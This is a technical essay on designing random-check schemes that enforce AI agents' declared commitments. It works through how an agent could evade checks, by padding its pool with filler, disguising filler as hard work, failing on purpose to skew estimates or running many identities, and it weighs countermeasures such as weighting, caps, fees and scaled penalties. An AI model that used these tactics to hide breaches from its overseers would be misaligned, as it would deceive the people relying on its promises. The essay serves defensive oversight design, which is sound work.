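She asks the candidate to state x/(x + y), the share of his total skill that lies in mathematics. She then gives him the mathematics test with that probability and the coding test otherwise. From the result and the stated share, she calculates the other skill. Suppose x is 0.6 and y is 0.2, so the true share is 75%. If he says 50%, half the time she tests mathematics, finds 0.6 and infers a total of 1.2. The other half of the time, she tests coding, finds 0.2 and infers a total of 0.4. Her estimates still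 average 0.8, the true total, so he gains nothing by lying.

The same method works for any number of claims if their values simply add up. The inspector checks one claim, chosen with probability

value of the claim / total value claimed.

In the direct-claims version of the scheme, someone caught in a single lie loses the credit for everything. A person who makes a false claim gains the value of that claim (g) and risks the total (L), so the rule is again g/L. These ratios always add up to 1, so one check is enough for a list of any length.

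Suppose the agent in the running example earns credit equal to its stakes. It has broken the 40-point promise and kept the other nine, which are worth 90. If it claims all 130 points, it escapes detection with probability 90/130, so it expects 90 points, the same as if it had admitted the breach. If it adds 900 points of filler, it escapes with probability 990/1,030 and expects 990 points, again the same as for an honest report. The filler makes detection less likely, but it increases the amount the agent would forfeit by just enough to cancel the benefit.

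This removes the reward for hiding a breach. As with stake weighting, the credit for keeping the promise must still be worth at least the 10 points the agent gains by breaking it.

#### When claims are worth more together

One check may not be enough if two claims are worth more together than separately. Suppose a customer values a backup of its data at 2 points, a move to a new server at 2 points, and both together at 10. An agent that had done only the backup could claim both jobs and hope for 10. To deter it, the enforcer must check the move at least 80% of the time, so that the agent's chance of getting the 10 points is worth no more than the 2 it would get by claiming only the backup. By the same reasoning, the enforcer must check the backup at least 80% of the time to deter an agent that had done only the move. These probabilities add up to 1.6, but with a single check they can add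 up to at most 1.

Carroll and Egorov give the exact condition for learning everything from one check. Let V(a) be the value of a full set of claims a, and let V(a|S) be its value if only the claims in group S are true and the rest are worth zero. Give each possible group a weight λ of zero or more, so that for every claim the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1. Full learning is possible if and only if

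V(a) ≤ the sum of λ × V(a|S) over all groups S

for every set of claims and every such choice of weights. With two claims, this means that the pair can't be worth more than the sum of its parts. It always holds when the value is *submodular*, which roughly means that each claim adds less the stronger the others are. It fails when the value is strictly *supermodular*, meaning that each claim adds more, as in the example of the backup.

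#### The checking rule must be fixed beforehand

The agent's list may also influence which items an inspector chooses to check. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) studies a buyer who can inspect one feature of a product and hasn't bound himself to a rule for choosing which one. The seller knows which features are good and wants a sale regardless of quality. In the outcomes the paper describes, the seller names the best features, and the buyer inspects one of them at random and buys if it is good.

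Suppose a product has one good feature out of three. A buyer who checks one at random finds it a third of the time. His chance rises to half if the seller names two features, including the good one, as the best, and he is certain to find it if she names only that one. The buyer knows she is steering him but may still follow her advice because he has no better information. Ball and Gao point out that Carroll and Egorov's condition fails in this setting. An enforcer that asked agents which promises best represented their work could end up checking the ones they had kept, so it should publish its selection rule before the pool opens and follow it.

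### Estimating difficulty and temptation

To weight commitments by temptation, the enforcer must estimate what the agent would gain by breaking each one. That gain includes the effort saved and anything else the agent would get, such as money it was supposed to pass on. If other agents typically spend 3 points' worth of computing time on a job, and the agent handles 7 points of a customer's money, the temptation is about 10 points.

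A commitment's difficulty measures how much effort the agent would save by breaking it, and indicates how often an honest agent will fail by accident. It doesn't measure what else the agent could gain by breaking it. Keeping bank details private may be easy, for example, but the agent could still profit by selling them. An enforcer that used difficulty alone would hardly ever check such a promise.

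#### Base rates

The simplest estimate of difficulty is the share of similar promises that other agents have broken. An enforcer with good records can calculate this easily, but it should use only promises it has checked, because an unchecked breach may appear in the records as a success.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record for each kind of work and noting how rigorous each check was. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, and another 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, as judged by experts. For a new security audit, only the security records count, so the second agent looks better. They also propose stricter checks when a job is riskier or an agent's ability is less certain. They haven't tested the proposal, and they list measuring a check's strength as an open problem.

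Dividing the records by kind of promise leaves few cases in each group. If agents broke one of 20 checked promises of some kind, the observed rate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The rate also depends on which agents take the work, so the hardest jobs can look easy if only the best agents accept them.

An agent can exploit base rates by labelling filler as a kind of work that often goes wrong. Its owner can also raise the failure rate for a kind of work by having other agents deliberately break promises to do it. If agents had broken one of 100 checked promises of that kind, another ten checked promises, all broken, would raise the rate from 1% to 10%.

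#### Trial runs

The enforcer can instead give the same task to several other agents and record how many succeed and how much effort they use. This measures the task's difficulty directly, so a misleading label doesn't affect the result. But five trial runs take about five times the work of the original task, and the enforcer would often do better to put that work into checking the promise. Trial runs make more sense for a few common tasks, because the enforcer can reuse the results for many commitments.

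Some promises can't be tried out. Another agent can show how hard it is to send a payment, but it won't have the same chance to keep the money. The agent that wrote the promise can also make a trial misleading by having the task depend on a file or password that only it has, so the other agents fail at something it finds easy.

#### The partner's valuation

It is easy to ask the partner who receives a promise how much it would lose if the agent broke it. For a payment, this loss is close to the agent's temptation to break the promise, because the agent gains what the partner loses. For other promises, the loss and the temptation can differ widely. A hospital might lose a great deal if an agent forgot to send a reminder, although the agent would save almost nothing by forgetting.

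A partner with the same owner as the agent can overstate the value of filler and understate the value of the risky promise. The enforcer could compare the stated values with prices paid in similar deals, or charge the partner a small percentage of the stated value as an insurance premium. The premium would make overstating filler more expensive, but it would also encourage honest partners to understate values.

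#### Forecasts

Outside forecasters can estimate the chance that a competent agent would keep each promise. The enforcer has to pay them in a way that rewards accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula that gives forecasters the highest average reward for stating what they believe. In one rule that Meir and colleagues use, a forecaster who states a probability x receives 2sx − x², where s is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects 0.49 for saying so, and 0.45 for saying either 50% or 90%.

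The agent that made the promise knows more than anyone else about its chances of keeping it, so the enforcer might prefer to ask the agent. Meir and colleagues designed a scheme for reports like this, which can turn out wrong even when they are honest. The scheme checks each report with a probability equal to the stated figure. A student who expects to score 70% on average does best to say 70%.

However, applying this to promises would send checks to the wrong places. An agent is almost certain to keep its filler promises, so it would honestly state a chance close to 100%, and the enforcer would check nearly all of them. The enforcer could be less likely to check promises the agent calls easy, but then the agent would have a reason to call its risky promise easy too. Outside forecasters don't have this motive unless they are connected to the agent, but a description that makes an easy task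 sound hard can still mislead them.

### Filler that only looks hard

All these estimates measure how hard a task is for agents in general, or how hard it appears to be. An agent can therefore choose tasks that are hard for others but easy for itself. It might promise to translate 40 technical manuals when it already has the translations, or to solve problems for which it has saved the answers. The enforcer would give these promises substantial weight, although keeping them takes no more effort than posting a status message.

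In the running example, two checks are enough as long as the required chances of being checked add up to no more than 2. The real commitments use 0.46, which leaves 1.54 for filler. The agent needs 39 pieces of filler to make the breach profitable if each looks as tempting as an ordinary commitment and takes up 0.04, or 16 if each looks as tempting as the risky commitment and takes up 0.10. When every commitment had the same chance of being checked, the agent needed only 11 pieces of any kind.

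For disguised filler to benefit the agent, the agent must also lose less than a break-even amount on each piece. Under the temptation-weighted draw, that amount is about 0.057 points for filler that looks ordinary and 0.14 for filler that looks risky, compared with 0.17 for any filler in an equal draw. The weighting therefore still helps when the disguise works perfectly, but it no longer makes padding pointless.

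If the scheme gives extra credit for difficult promises, the agent also earns that credit for each translation it already has on file, so disguised filler is more likely than plain filler to be worth the effort.

#### Updating the estimates

The enforcer can respond by revising its estimates after each check. Suppose it bases its weights on failure rates, and other agents fail at this kind of translation 10% of the time. It might treat this as equivalent to one failure in ten earlier checks on the agent. After n more checks in which the agent kept every promise, the estimate falls to

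1/(10 + n).

Ten successful checks halve the estimate to 5%, and the agent would then need 78 pieces of filler instead of 39. But at two checks per period, ten checks take at least five periods, and the agent may have broken its promise and left by then. It could also switch from translations to another kind of task whenever the estimate fell.

An agent could even fail on purpose to keep the estimate high. To appear to fail 10% of the time, it would have to break one in ten of its translation promises. Even if both checks fell on translations every period, the enforcer would find an average of 0.2 of these failures per period. Each would lose the agent 25 points, so its average loss would be 5 points, half of its gain from the breach. With enough filler that takes very little effort, the agent would still gain overall.

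Updating would also lower the estimates for a very skilled honest agent, which would then receive less credit for difficult work. The enforcer could avoid this by updating the estimate for each kind of task using only other agents' results, but then it would never discover that an agent has the translations on file.

The results of checks reveal even less about temptation. A promise that an agent keeps because it fears a check looks the same in the records as one it was never tempted to break. An enforcer that took a run of kept promises as a sign of low temptation would reduce its checks until breaking a promise became profitable. The inspector in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model of learning has this problem, since it never finds out what a deterred person would otherwise have done.

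To learn how much checking is needed, their inspector has to try different rates, and some turn out too low or wastefully high. Its extra loss is how much more it loses in total than an inspector who used the best fixed rate from the start. With one kind of claim to check, the extra loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T if temptations are spread smoothly and small ones are more common than large ones. It can grow as fast as T^(2/3) if temptations cluster at particular values. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million would cut the extra loss per round about tenfold in the smooth case, and less than fivefold in the worst clustered case.

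These results assume that the inspector meets a new person each round. If the same people return, as agents with long records do, they can cheat less for a while to make the inspector think that a low inspection rate is enough.

A check can reveal disguised filler more directly if the enforcer looks at how the agent did the work. If other agents take an hour to translate a manual and this one delivers it in two seconds, it probably had the translation already. The agent could hide this by running pointless computations, but each piece of filler would then use more resources. In the example, losing an extra 0.06 points per piece would be enough to make padding with ordinary-looking promises unprofitable.

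## Limiting entry to the pool: caps, fees and rules on the mix

Even when the enforcer weights the draw, an agent can add as many commitments as it likes, and filler that looks difficult will still attract some of the checks. The enforcer can also restrict the pool itself by capping the number of commitments, charging for each one, or requiring a certain mix of easy and hard ones. These rules all make padding harder, but they also burden honest agents that make many small promises.

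### Pool caps

A *pool cap* is an upper limit on how many commitments one agent may declare in a period. If every commitment has the same chance of selection, the enforcer should set the cap at or below kL/g, the pool size above which an agent gains on average by breaking a commitment. That size is 20 in the running example. With a cap of 15, the chance of selection can't fall below 13%, and the agent would lose at least 3.3 points on average by breaking a commitment.

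The cap has to be set for the most tempting commitment the enforcer wants to protect. If the agent could gain 25 points from a breach instead of 10, the formula would give a cap of 8, which is less than the agent's ten real commitments. A cap keeps filler out, but it can't make up for having too few checks for an honest pool.

An agent can still pad up to the cap as insurance against accidents. The agent that fails to keep its difficult promise 30% of the time could add ten pieces of filler at 0.1 points each, which would cut its expected loss from 6 points to 3.

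The worst side effect of a cap is that it can keep real commitments out of the pool. An agent with 35 real commitments and a cap of 20 has to leave out 15, and if it chooses which, it will leave out those it might break. Those commitments then have no chance of being checked, whereas padding only lowers the chance. The enforcer could require the agent to register any commitment that its partner wants in the pool, even if this takes the agent over its cap. But the enforcer would then need to run more checks, and a partner with the same owner as the agent could use the exception to add filler.

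Alternatively, the enforcer could sell extra places and spend the fees on extra checks. To keep the chance of a check at 10% or more, the fees from every ten extra places must cover one check. If a check costs the enforcer 5 points, each extra place would cost 0.5 points, and the agent with 35 commitments would pay 7.5 points for the 15 above its cap.

### Entry fees

An *entry fee* is a charge for each commitment the agent declares. If the enforcer sets no cap, the fee must be high enough that the agent loses more than the break-even amount on each piece of filler, about 0.17 points in the running example. Effort adds to that loss and credit reduces it, so if a piece of filler takes 0.02 points' worth of effort and earns 0.05 points of credit, the fee must be about 0.20 points.

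The required fee rises in proportion to the number of risky commitments. It is much lower if the enforcer spends the money on checks, because the fees on filler then fund some of the checks that the filler was meant to dilute. The table assumes that the agent's first ten commitments are free, that filler takes no effort and earns no credit, and that a check costs the enforcer 5 points.

| Risky commitments among the original ten | Fee needed if it doesn't pay for checks | Fee needed if it pays for extra checks |
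|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 0.31 |

For example, with one risky commitment and a fee of 0.11, the agent's best plan is to add 30 pieces of filler. The fees on this filler total 3.3 points and fund two-thirds of an extra check. The chance that the enforcer checks the risky commitment is then 2.67/40, which gives an expected loss of 6.7 points. The fees and the expected loss together cancel the agent's gain of 10.

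A fee of 0.5 would be enough for any number of risky commitments with the same gain and loss, because the chance of a check couldn't fall below 10%. This helps an enforcer that can't tell how many temptations an agent has.

The fee must be non-refundable. A deposit returned when the agent keeps its promise hardly discourages filler, because the agent will almost certainly keep a filler promise. If the agent loses 0.1% of a point's value by having it tied up for a week, a week-long deposit would have to be about 170 points per commitment to discourage padding as well as a fee of 0.17 points.

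Fees also discourage useful promises. An agent that would gain 0.3 points by promising to confirm a delivery address won't declare the promise if the fee is 0.69, even if the customer wants it. A monitoring agent with 100 small but real commitments would lose about 62 points per period in fees on the 90 that aren't free. If the enforcer also punishes agents for leaving promises out, as the IRS did with tax shelters, a cautious agent has to choose between fees on trivial entries and the risk of a penalty. It may decide to promise less.

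### Rules on the mix

Some rules exclude whole categories from the pool. In the United States, employers of commercial truck drivers must test a random selection of them for drugs and alcohol. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Testing Pool Inclusions* (2020) states that employers may not add to this pool drivers of lighter vehicles who don't need a commercial licence. Employers may test these drivers too, but may not present the tests as federal ones. If the number of tests stayed the same, each person added to the pool would make the commercial drivers less likely to be tested.

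An enforcer could similarly exclude status messages from the draw. But this works only for filler the enforcer can define in advance, and the agent can switch to another kind. A broader rule would require the pool's spread of difficulty to match a *reference spread*, such as the usual mix for agents doing similar work. If one in ten of those agents' commitments is hard, the rule might require one in ten to be hard in every pool.

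In the running example, the agent has one hard commitment among its original ten. Under this rule, it would have to add a hard commitment with every nine pieces of easy filler. If it loses 0.01 points on each piece of easy filler, padding stops benefiting it once keeping a hard commitment brings a net loss of about 1.6 points. The rule therefore deters padding as an entry fee would, but through the effort of keeping the extra hard commitments.

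#### Budgeting what people may claim

The idea of holding someone's claims to a known distribution comes from economics. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give the example of two people who must choose between options a and b. Each person prefers one option either mildly (by 1 point) or strongly (by 2), and the four possible preferences are equally likely. The best rule would pick the option with the greater total support, but each person would then always claim a strong preference.

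Suppose instead that the two have many such decisions to make, K in all, and each must report each of the four preferences on exactly K/4 of them. Someone who exaggerates a mild preference must then understate a strong one on another decision. He gains influence where it is worth 1 point to him and gives it up where it is worth 2, so he does best by reporting as truthfully as the quota allows.

The general theorem covers any number of people and possible preferences. As the number of decisions grows, the share that differ from the desired outcome shrinks towards zero, and even groups that collude gain almost nothing. The method needs no payments, but the decisions must be independent copies of one another, and the planner must know how often each preference occurs. The desired rule must also be efficient, meaning no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone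 else worse off.

A quota forces some honest people to misreport, because their real preferences rarely match it exactly. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness. In the voting example, an honest person would have to misreport about 15% of the time on average with 20 decisions, and about 1.5% with 2,000.

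#### Why the result doesn't carry over to padding

In Jackson and Sonnenschein's model, the quota works because the planner sets the number of decisions and nobody can add easy ones. A rule on the mix of commitments uses the same kind of quota without that condition, because an agent can add commitments to the pool.

The enforcer might instead use a quota for labels, asking the agent to mark exactly one commitment in ten as hard and then checking the marked ones more often. This would fail if the label brought only extra checks. In the voting example, people want to use their strong claims on the decisions they care about most. But an agent would want the extra checks to fall on promises it intends to keep, so it would label those, whether or not they were hard. To prevent this, the label would also have to bring enough extra credit to make up for the checks.

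Honest agents with small pools can also fail the test. Suppose each of an honest agent's commitments has a 10% chance of being hard. In a pool of ten, there is a 35% chance that none are hard, and the agent would fail. If the enforcer instead applied a lower minimum to larger pools, such as 5% of 100 commitments, the same agent would fail about 2% of the time. But an agent with one hard commitment could then declare 19 easy ones, and an agent with four could declare 76. A pool of 80 would need far more than two checks.

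Specialists would fail the test more often. An agent that only writes hourly status reports has an easy pool because its customers want easy work. To pass, it would have to make hard promises outside its field or leave some of its real ones undeclared. The enforcer could give specialists their own reference spread, but a cheat could then claim to be a specialist. A cheat could also pass with no extra effort by declaring filler that only looks hard, such as a promise to translate manuals it has already translated.

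Most enforcers would do better to use the same information on difficulty to divide the pool into strata. The agent can then declare any mix it likes, and easy filler lowers the chance of a check only for other easy commitments.

### How chemical weapons inspectors choose sites

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has long drawn random samples from lists that the inspected parties write. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state declares its *other chemical production facilities*, which are ordinary plants that could make ingredients for chemical weapons. In 2015, 4,278 of these sites were open to inspection, and the OPCW had a budget for 169 inspections, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015).

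Part IX of the treaty's verification annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the rules for which sites go on the list. A site belongs there if it produced more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. It is harder for a state to create such a site than for an agent to write a promise.

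Inspectors must select sites at random, using three weighting factors:

- an equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
- what the OPCW knows about the site and its activities;
- proposals from the member states.

#### The limit on inspections

The treaty also protects states from too many visits. The most inspections that one state may receive in a year is

3 + 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

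The count of declared sites includes those that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large industrial uses but could also be used in weapons. Inspections of those sites also count towards the limit. Dividing the limit by the number of declared sites gives the highest possible average chance that a site is inspected.

| Declared sites | Most inspections per year | Highest average chance per site |
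|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The limit caps the number of inspections per state (k in the dilution formula) but not the number of sites on the list (M). This makes sense when the aim is to spare states a burden, but it would weaken a scheme for checking commitments. If an enforcer applied the same limit to each agent in the running example, the chance of a check would fall below the required 10% in any pool of more than 60 commitments, however many checks the enforcer had the capacity to make.

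#### From states to sites

When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW drew a state first and then a site within that state. From 2002 to 2007, every state had the same chance of being drawn (Sengupta and Hassan, *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). There were about 100 inspections a year and 77 states with sites to inspect, so each state could expect about 1.3 inspections a year. The average chance per site was therefore about 1.3% in a state with 100 sites and about 0.13% in a state with 1,000. Similarly, if an enforcer gives each agent the same number of checks however long its list, an agent can lower the chance of a check on each commitment by declaring more of them.

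The method that the OPCW adopted in 2007 and used from 2008 draws sites in one step. Half of a site's chance depends on geography. For this half, a state with n sites receives

1 + ½√n

points, which its sites share equally. A state with 100 sites gets 6 points, or 0.06 per site. A state with 1,000 gets about 16.8, or 0.017 per site. Ten times as many sites therefore reduce the points per site by 72%, compared with 90% under the older method.

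The other half depends on a score for how relevant each site is to the treaty. The state's points rise with the square root of its total score, and its sites share them in proportion to their own scores. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the current version of the score:

relevance = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A.

N is the number of plants on the site that make the relevant chemicals. M depends on the amount produced and is highest for sites that make between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the kind of product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A reduces the score of a site that had an inspection in the past ten years. A site with four plants and the highest value for every other factor scores 1,176, while a small site with one plant may score 1.

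A longer list affects the two halves very differently. If a state has ten sites that score 100 each and adds 90 that score 1 each, each original site loses about 77% of its geographical points but only about 4% of its relevance points. The relevance half works like temptation weighting, since unimportant entries barely affect it.

Sengupta and Hassan tested these rules by estimating the number of states in which inspectors would find a violation. The 2007 formula did better than the two earlier ones and was close to the best possible. The best formula stops giving a state more weight above 340 sites, where the treaty's limit stops rising. However, they assumed that an inspection is equally likely to reveal a violation at any site in any state. This assumption leaves out dilution, because it makes inspecting an unimportant site as useful as inspecting any other.

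#### Groups of similar relevance

Since 2012 the OPCW has also sorted each state's uninspected sites into pools A, B and C, according to whether their relevance is in the top, middle or bottom third for that state. It combines the A pools of all states into one, and does the same for B and C. It sets aside some inspections for repeat visits, then chooses the sites for 85% of the rest from pool A, 10% from B and 5% from C.

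The results show a moderate preference for relevant sites. In 2017, high-relevance sites made up 16% of the total and received 37% of inspections, according to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2018). In the plan for 2022, they made up 22% of the total and were due to receive 40% of inspections, according to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). A high-relevance site was therefore about three times as likely as another site to be inspected in 2017, and 2.4 times as likely under the 2022 plan.

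Within pool A, the score made little difference in 2022. Low-relevance sites made up 14% of the pool but 25% of the sites the OPCW selected from it. One possible reason is the formula for a state's geographical points, which gives 1.5 points to a state's only site in the pool but about 0.03 to each site of a state with 350.

In 2022 some states reached the treaty's limit, and the OPCW moved their remaining inspections to other states. This lowered the correlation between the number of sites in a state and the number of inspections it received from 0.98 to 0.89.

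An enforcer that copied the three pools should divide them at fixed levels of temptation instead of into thirds. Suppose an agent has 30 commitments, and the enforcer puts the ten most tempting into pool A. If the agent adds 30 filler commitments, the top third grows to 20, and ten less tempting commitments move up into pool A. If the enforcer draws a fixed number from that pool with equal chances, each of the ten most tempting is now half as likely to be drawn, although no filler has entered the pool. With a fixed boundary, the filler would not change pool A.

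### When to close the pool

The OPCW fixes its list of declarations before it draws from it. States report each year's activity by the end of the following March, so declarations on 2025 were due by 31 March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). Gulay and Forman report that staff then check the data, run trial selections, correct errors and freeze the data before the Director-General runs the selection program. For the 2022 inspections, the OPCW used the declarations as they stood on 5 November 2021.

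OPCW staff warned in 2011 that a late declaration can keep a site out of the draw, and that an inaccurate one can send inspectors to a site that is irrelevant or not open to inspection. Anyone enforcing an agent's commitments faces both problems on a much shorter timescale, because the agent makes new promises every day.

As in the basic scheme, the enforcer should accept no additions once the pool has closed. Promises made later can go into the next period's pool. The enforcer should assign each promise to a period by the date it was made. If the enforcer used the deadline instead, an agent would set deadlines that put its risky promises in the period with the longest list.

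Withdrawals need the same treatment as additions. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 points for each filler promise it keeps, which is enough to make padding unprofitable in the running example. If it could withdraw its filler right after the draw, it would lose only the 0.001 points of effort it takes to write each promise. It would then add more than 400 of them and expect a net gain of about 9 points.

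Plans sometimes change for honest reasons, and a customer may release an agent from a commitment. The enforcer can allow for this by marking the commitment as released and leaving it in the pool. If the draw selects it, the enforcer asks the customer to confirm the release and then draws a replacement. Without a replacement, an agent could pad the pool with released commitments.

### Several identities

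A cap or free allowance for each agent does little if one owner can run many agents. Registration is cheap in the open markets for AI agents, which had more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

Suppose ten agents like the one in the running example share a pool of 100 commitments and 20 checks, and each identity may declare at most 20 commitments. The owner of one agent adds ten filler commitments under that agent's name and opens five new identities with 20 each. No identity exceeds the cap, but the pool now holds 210 commitments. The chance of a check falls from 20% to 9.5%, and the breach is profitable if filler is free.

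The enforcer could cap the total number of entries in the common pool, but an owner could then fill it with trivial entries and leave no room for honest agents. Giving each identity its own pool and its own two checks would restore the protection, since filler under one identity wouldn't lower the chance of a check on a promise under another. But every new identity would require two more checks a period. At 5 points per check, the enforcer would spend 1,000 points a period checking an owner with 100 identities, so it would have to charge each identity about 10 points a period to cover the checks.

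Applying the cap to owners instead of agents is cheaper if the enforcer can tell who owns which agents. The enforcer might require proof of identity or trace where each account got its money, as Xiong and colleagues did for reviewers. An owner can evade both checks by using other people's names and separate sources of funds. A fee for each commitment, with no free allowance, is harder to escape this way because owners pay the same total however many names they use.

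#### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit how much money honest agents can lose to a group of fake identities, without detecting them. Each agent states how much it trusts certain others, for example 10 points. A payment can go through only if a chain of trust links the buyer to the seller, with enough unused trust at every link. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback frees it and adds a new direct link from buyer to seller, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

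Every chain from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller must include a link from an honest agent to a dishonest one, so the total trust on those links limits how much money is at risk at any moment. If two honest agents each trust a cheat with 10 points, the limit is 20. The cheat can create thousands of identities that claim to trust one another completely, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents have given.

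A new seller that nobody trusts yet can buy some initial trust by paying a nonrefundable fee. A trusted founding agent then extends it trust equal to the fee, as long as that founder's budget lasts. Splitting the fee across more identities doesn't buy any more trust.

The researchers attached up to 10,000 fake identities to artificial networks and to a network they had built from Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler rules, which counted good reviews or added up their value, but stayed the same under AgentValve. The test mainly confirms a result that the paper also proves, and it ran on a local copy of a blockchain, without real customers.

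This protection can also block honest agents' payments. In a sample of 100 payments on the Ethereum-based network, only half went through under the most permissive settings. Forty-four would have failed under any settings, because the agents along the way had not extended enough trust. In larger and denser artificial networks, almost all payments went through.

The limit also applies only to the amount at risk at one time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system frees the reserved trust and the cheat can use it again, so total losses can grow well beyond the limit.

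An enforcer could ration places in a pool in a way similar to AgentValve, although AgentValve itself has no declared pool or random checks. Established partners would vouch for an agent to have a certain number of places, and the agent could declare only that many commitments. If honest partners vouched for 20 places in total for one owner's agents, the owner could enter 20 commitments, whether it used one identity or 10,000.

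This version lacks one of AgentValve's safeguards. In AgentValve, bad feedback uses up the trust on every link that carried the payment, so trust in a known cheat runs out. An agent that fills its places with filler such as status messages gets no bad feedback, because it keeps those promises, so a partner could go on vouching for it. The enforcer would have to give each partner only a few places to hand out, and new agents with no partners would need another way in, such as a fee.

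## Setting penalties that padding cannot dilute

Caps, fees and rationed places are meant to keep filler out of the pool. An enforcer can instead leave the pool open and raise the penalty in proportion to the pool's size. Filler still lowers the chance that the enforcer checks a risky commitment, but an agent that is caught loses more.

### Trading the chance of a penalty against its size

The idea comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of conviction, p, and the punishment, f. If they care only about their average result, deterrence depends on the product pf. A government could then halve p and double f without changing the number of offences, and would save money on police and courts. Becker concluded that for such offenders the cheapest policy is a chance of conviction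 close to zero and a very large punishment.

An agent that pads its pool cuts p for its own benefit, and the enforcer has to supply the matching rise in f. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If the chance of detection is fixed at p and an offence does harm h, the best fine is h/p. For a declared pool, let X be the *intended penalty*, the average loss that the enforcer wants a breach to carry. Dividing it by the selection probability gives

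penalty = X ÷ (k/M) = XM/k.

The agent's expected loss from a breach is then k/M × XM/k, which is X at any pool size. In the running example, X must be at least 10 points, the gain from the breach, to deter it, so the total loss must be at least 50 points in a pool of 10, 225 in a pool of 45 and 500 in a pool of 100. With the loss fixed at 100, the agent in a pool of 45 would lose only 4.4 points on average.

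Under this rule, filler no longer protects a deliberate cheat, who still loses something on each piece. Filler doesn't work as insurance either, because the honest agent that fails to keep its difficult promise 30% of the time loses 3 points on average, however much filler it adds.

Mistakes by the checker raise the required penalty. Polinsky and Shavell point out that false findings of breach weaken deterrence, just as missed breaches do, because an agent that might be punished anyway has less reason to behave. If checks miss 10% of breaches and wrongly report 2% of kept promises as broken, the enforcer must further divide the penalty by 0.88, which raises it from 225 to about 256.

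Courts rarely apply the rule exactly. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) explains that if the chance of punishment varies between defendants, the multiplier has to vary too. Most legal systems use something cruder, such as triple damages in US antitrust cases or the same fine for every driver who ignores a stop sign. A court would have to guess each defendant's chance of being caught, but the enforcer of a declared pool knows the exact chance after the pool closes.

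In a stake-weighted draw, the enforcer divides X by each commitment's own chance of a check. The risky commitment, with a stake of 40, has a 62% chance in the original pool, so a loss of about 16 points is enough. If the agent declared a stake of 1 instead, the chance would fall to 2.2% and the required loss would rise to 455. The rule also counteracts understated stakes, as long as the enforcer bases X on its own estimate of the temptation, not the declared stake.

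### Extrapolating from a sample

*Extrapolation* uses the same multiplication to estimate the number of failures. An inspector who checks a fraction of the entries multiplies the failures found by the inverse of that fraction and bases the penalty on that estimate. Suppose the penalty is 10 points per estimated breach. If two checks in a pool of 45 find one breach, the estimate is 22.5 breaches and the penalty is 225 points, the same as before.

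Contractors for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, recover overpayments from doctors and care companies this way. *Maxmed Healthcare, Inc. v. Burwell* (2016) concerned a home health care company in San Antonio. A contractor reviewed 40 of its claims and denied 39. Based on that sample, Medicare demanded $773,967. A second contractor confirmed the findings on appeal, and the company took the case to federal court.

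The U.S. Code's *Title 42* allows contractors to extrapolate only if the government has determined that one of two conditions holds:

- there is "a sustained or high level of payment error";
- documented attempts to teach the provider the rules have failed to correct the error.

The law also bars administrative or judicial review of a finding that the error level is sustained or high. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a dispute that this bar partly settled, involving a provider called Balko. An administrative judge held that the contractor had not documented either condition well enough, and ordered Balko to repay only the amounts on the reviewed claims. The Medicare Appeals Council reversed the decision on extrapolation because it had no jurisdiction to review the finding of a high error level.

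An enforcer that copied the first condition would make padding effective again. The earlier agent that broke 4 of its 20 real commitments had a failure rate of 20%, which 80 filler commitments reduced to 4%. If the enforcer could extrapolate only from failure rates above 10%, the filler would protect the agent from extrapolation. A condition based on the number of breaches, or on the stakes involved, would be harder to dilute.

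Medicare also allows for sampling error. According to Noridian's *Extrapolation*, a contractor's guide, most methods resolve this uncertainty in the provider's favour, and the official manual recommends charging the lower bound of a 90% confidence level. This makes little difference when 39 of 40 sampled claims are bad, because the lower bound is still about 91%. But the effect is large with only two checks. If one of two checks in a pool of 45 finds a breach, an exact lower bound is 3 breaches, compared with a point estimate of 22.5. The charge falls from 225 points to 30, and the expected loss from a single breach falls to 1.3. An enforcer with few checks can't be this cautious and still deter anyone unless it charges much more per breach.

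### Forfeiting credit on the whole pool

An enforcer might instead cancel the agent's credit for the whole pool after one proven breach. A larger pool then seems to put more at risk, but this depends on what the filler is worth.

Let A be everything the agent would lose without any filler, b the credit it earns for each piece of filler, and F the number of pieces. If N is the size of the pool before padding, the expected loss from one breach is

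k(A + bF)/(N + F).

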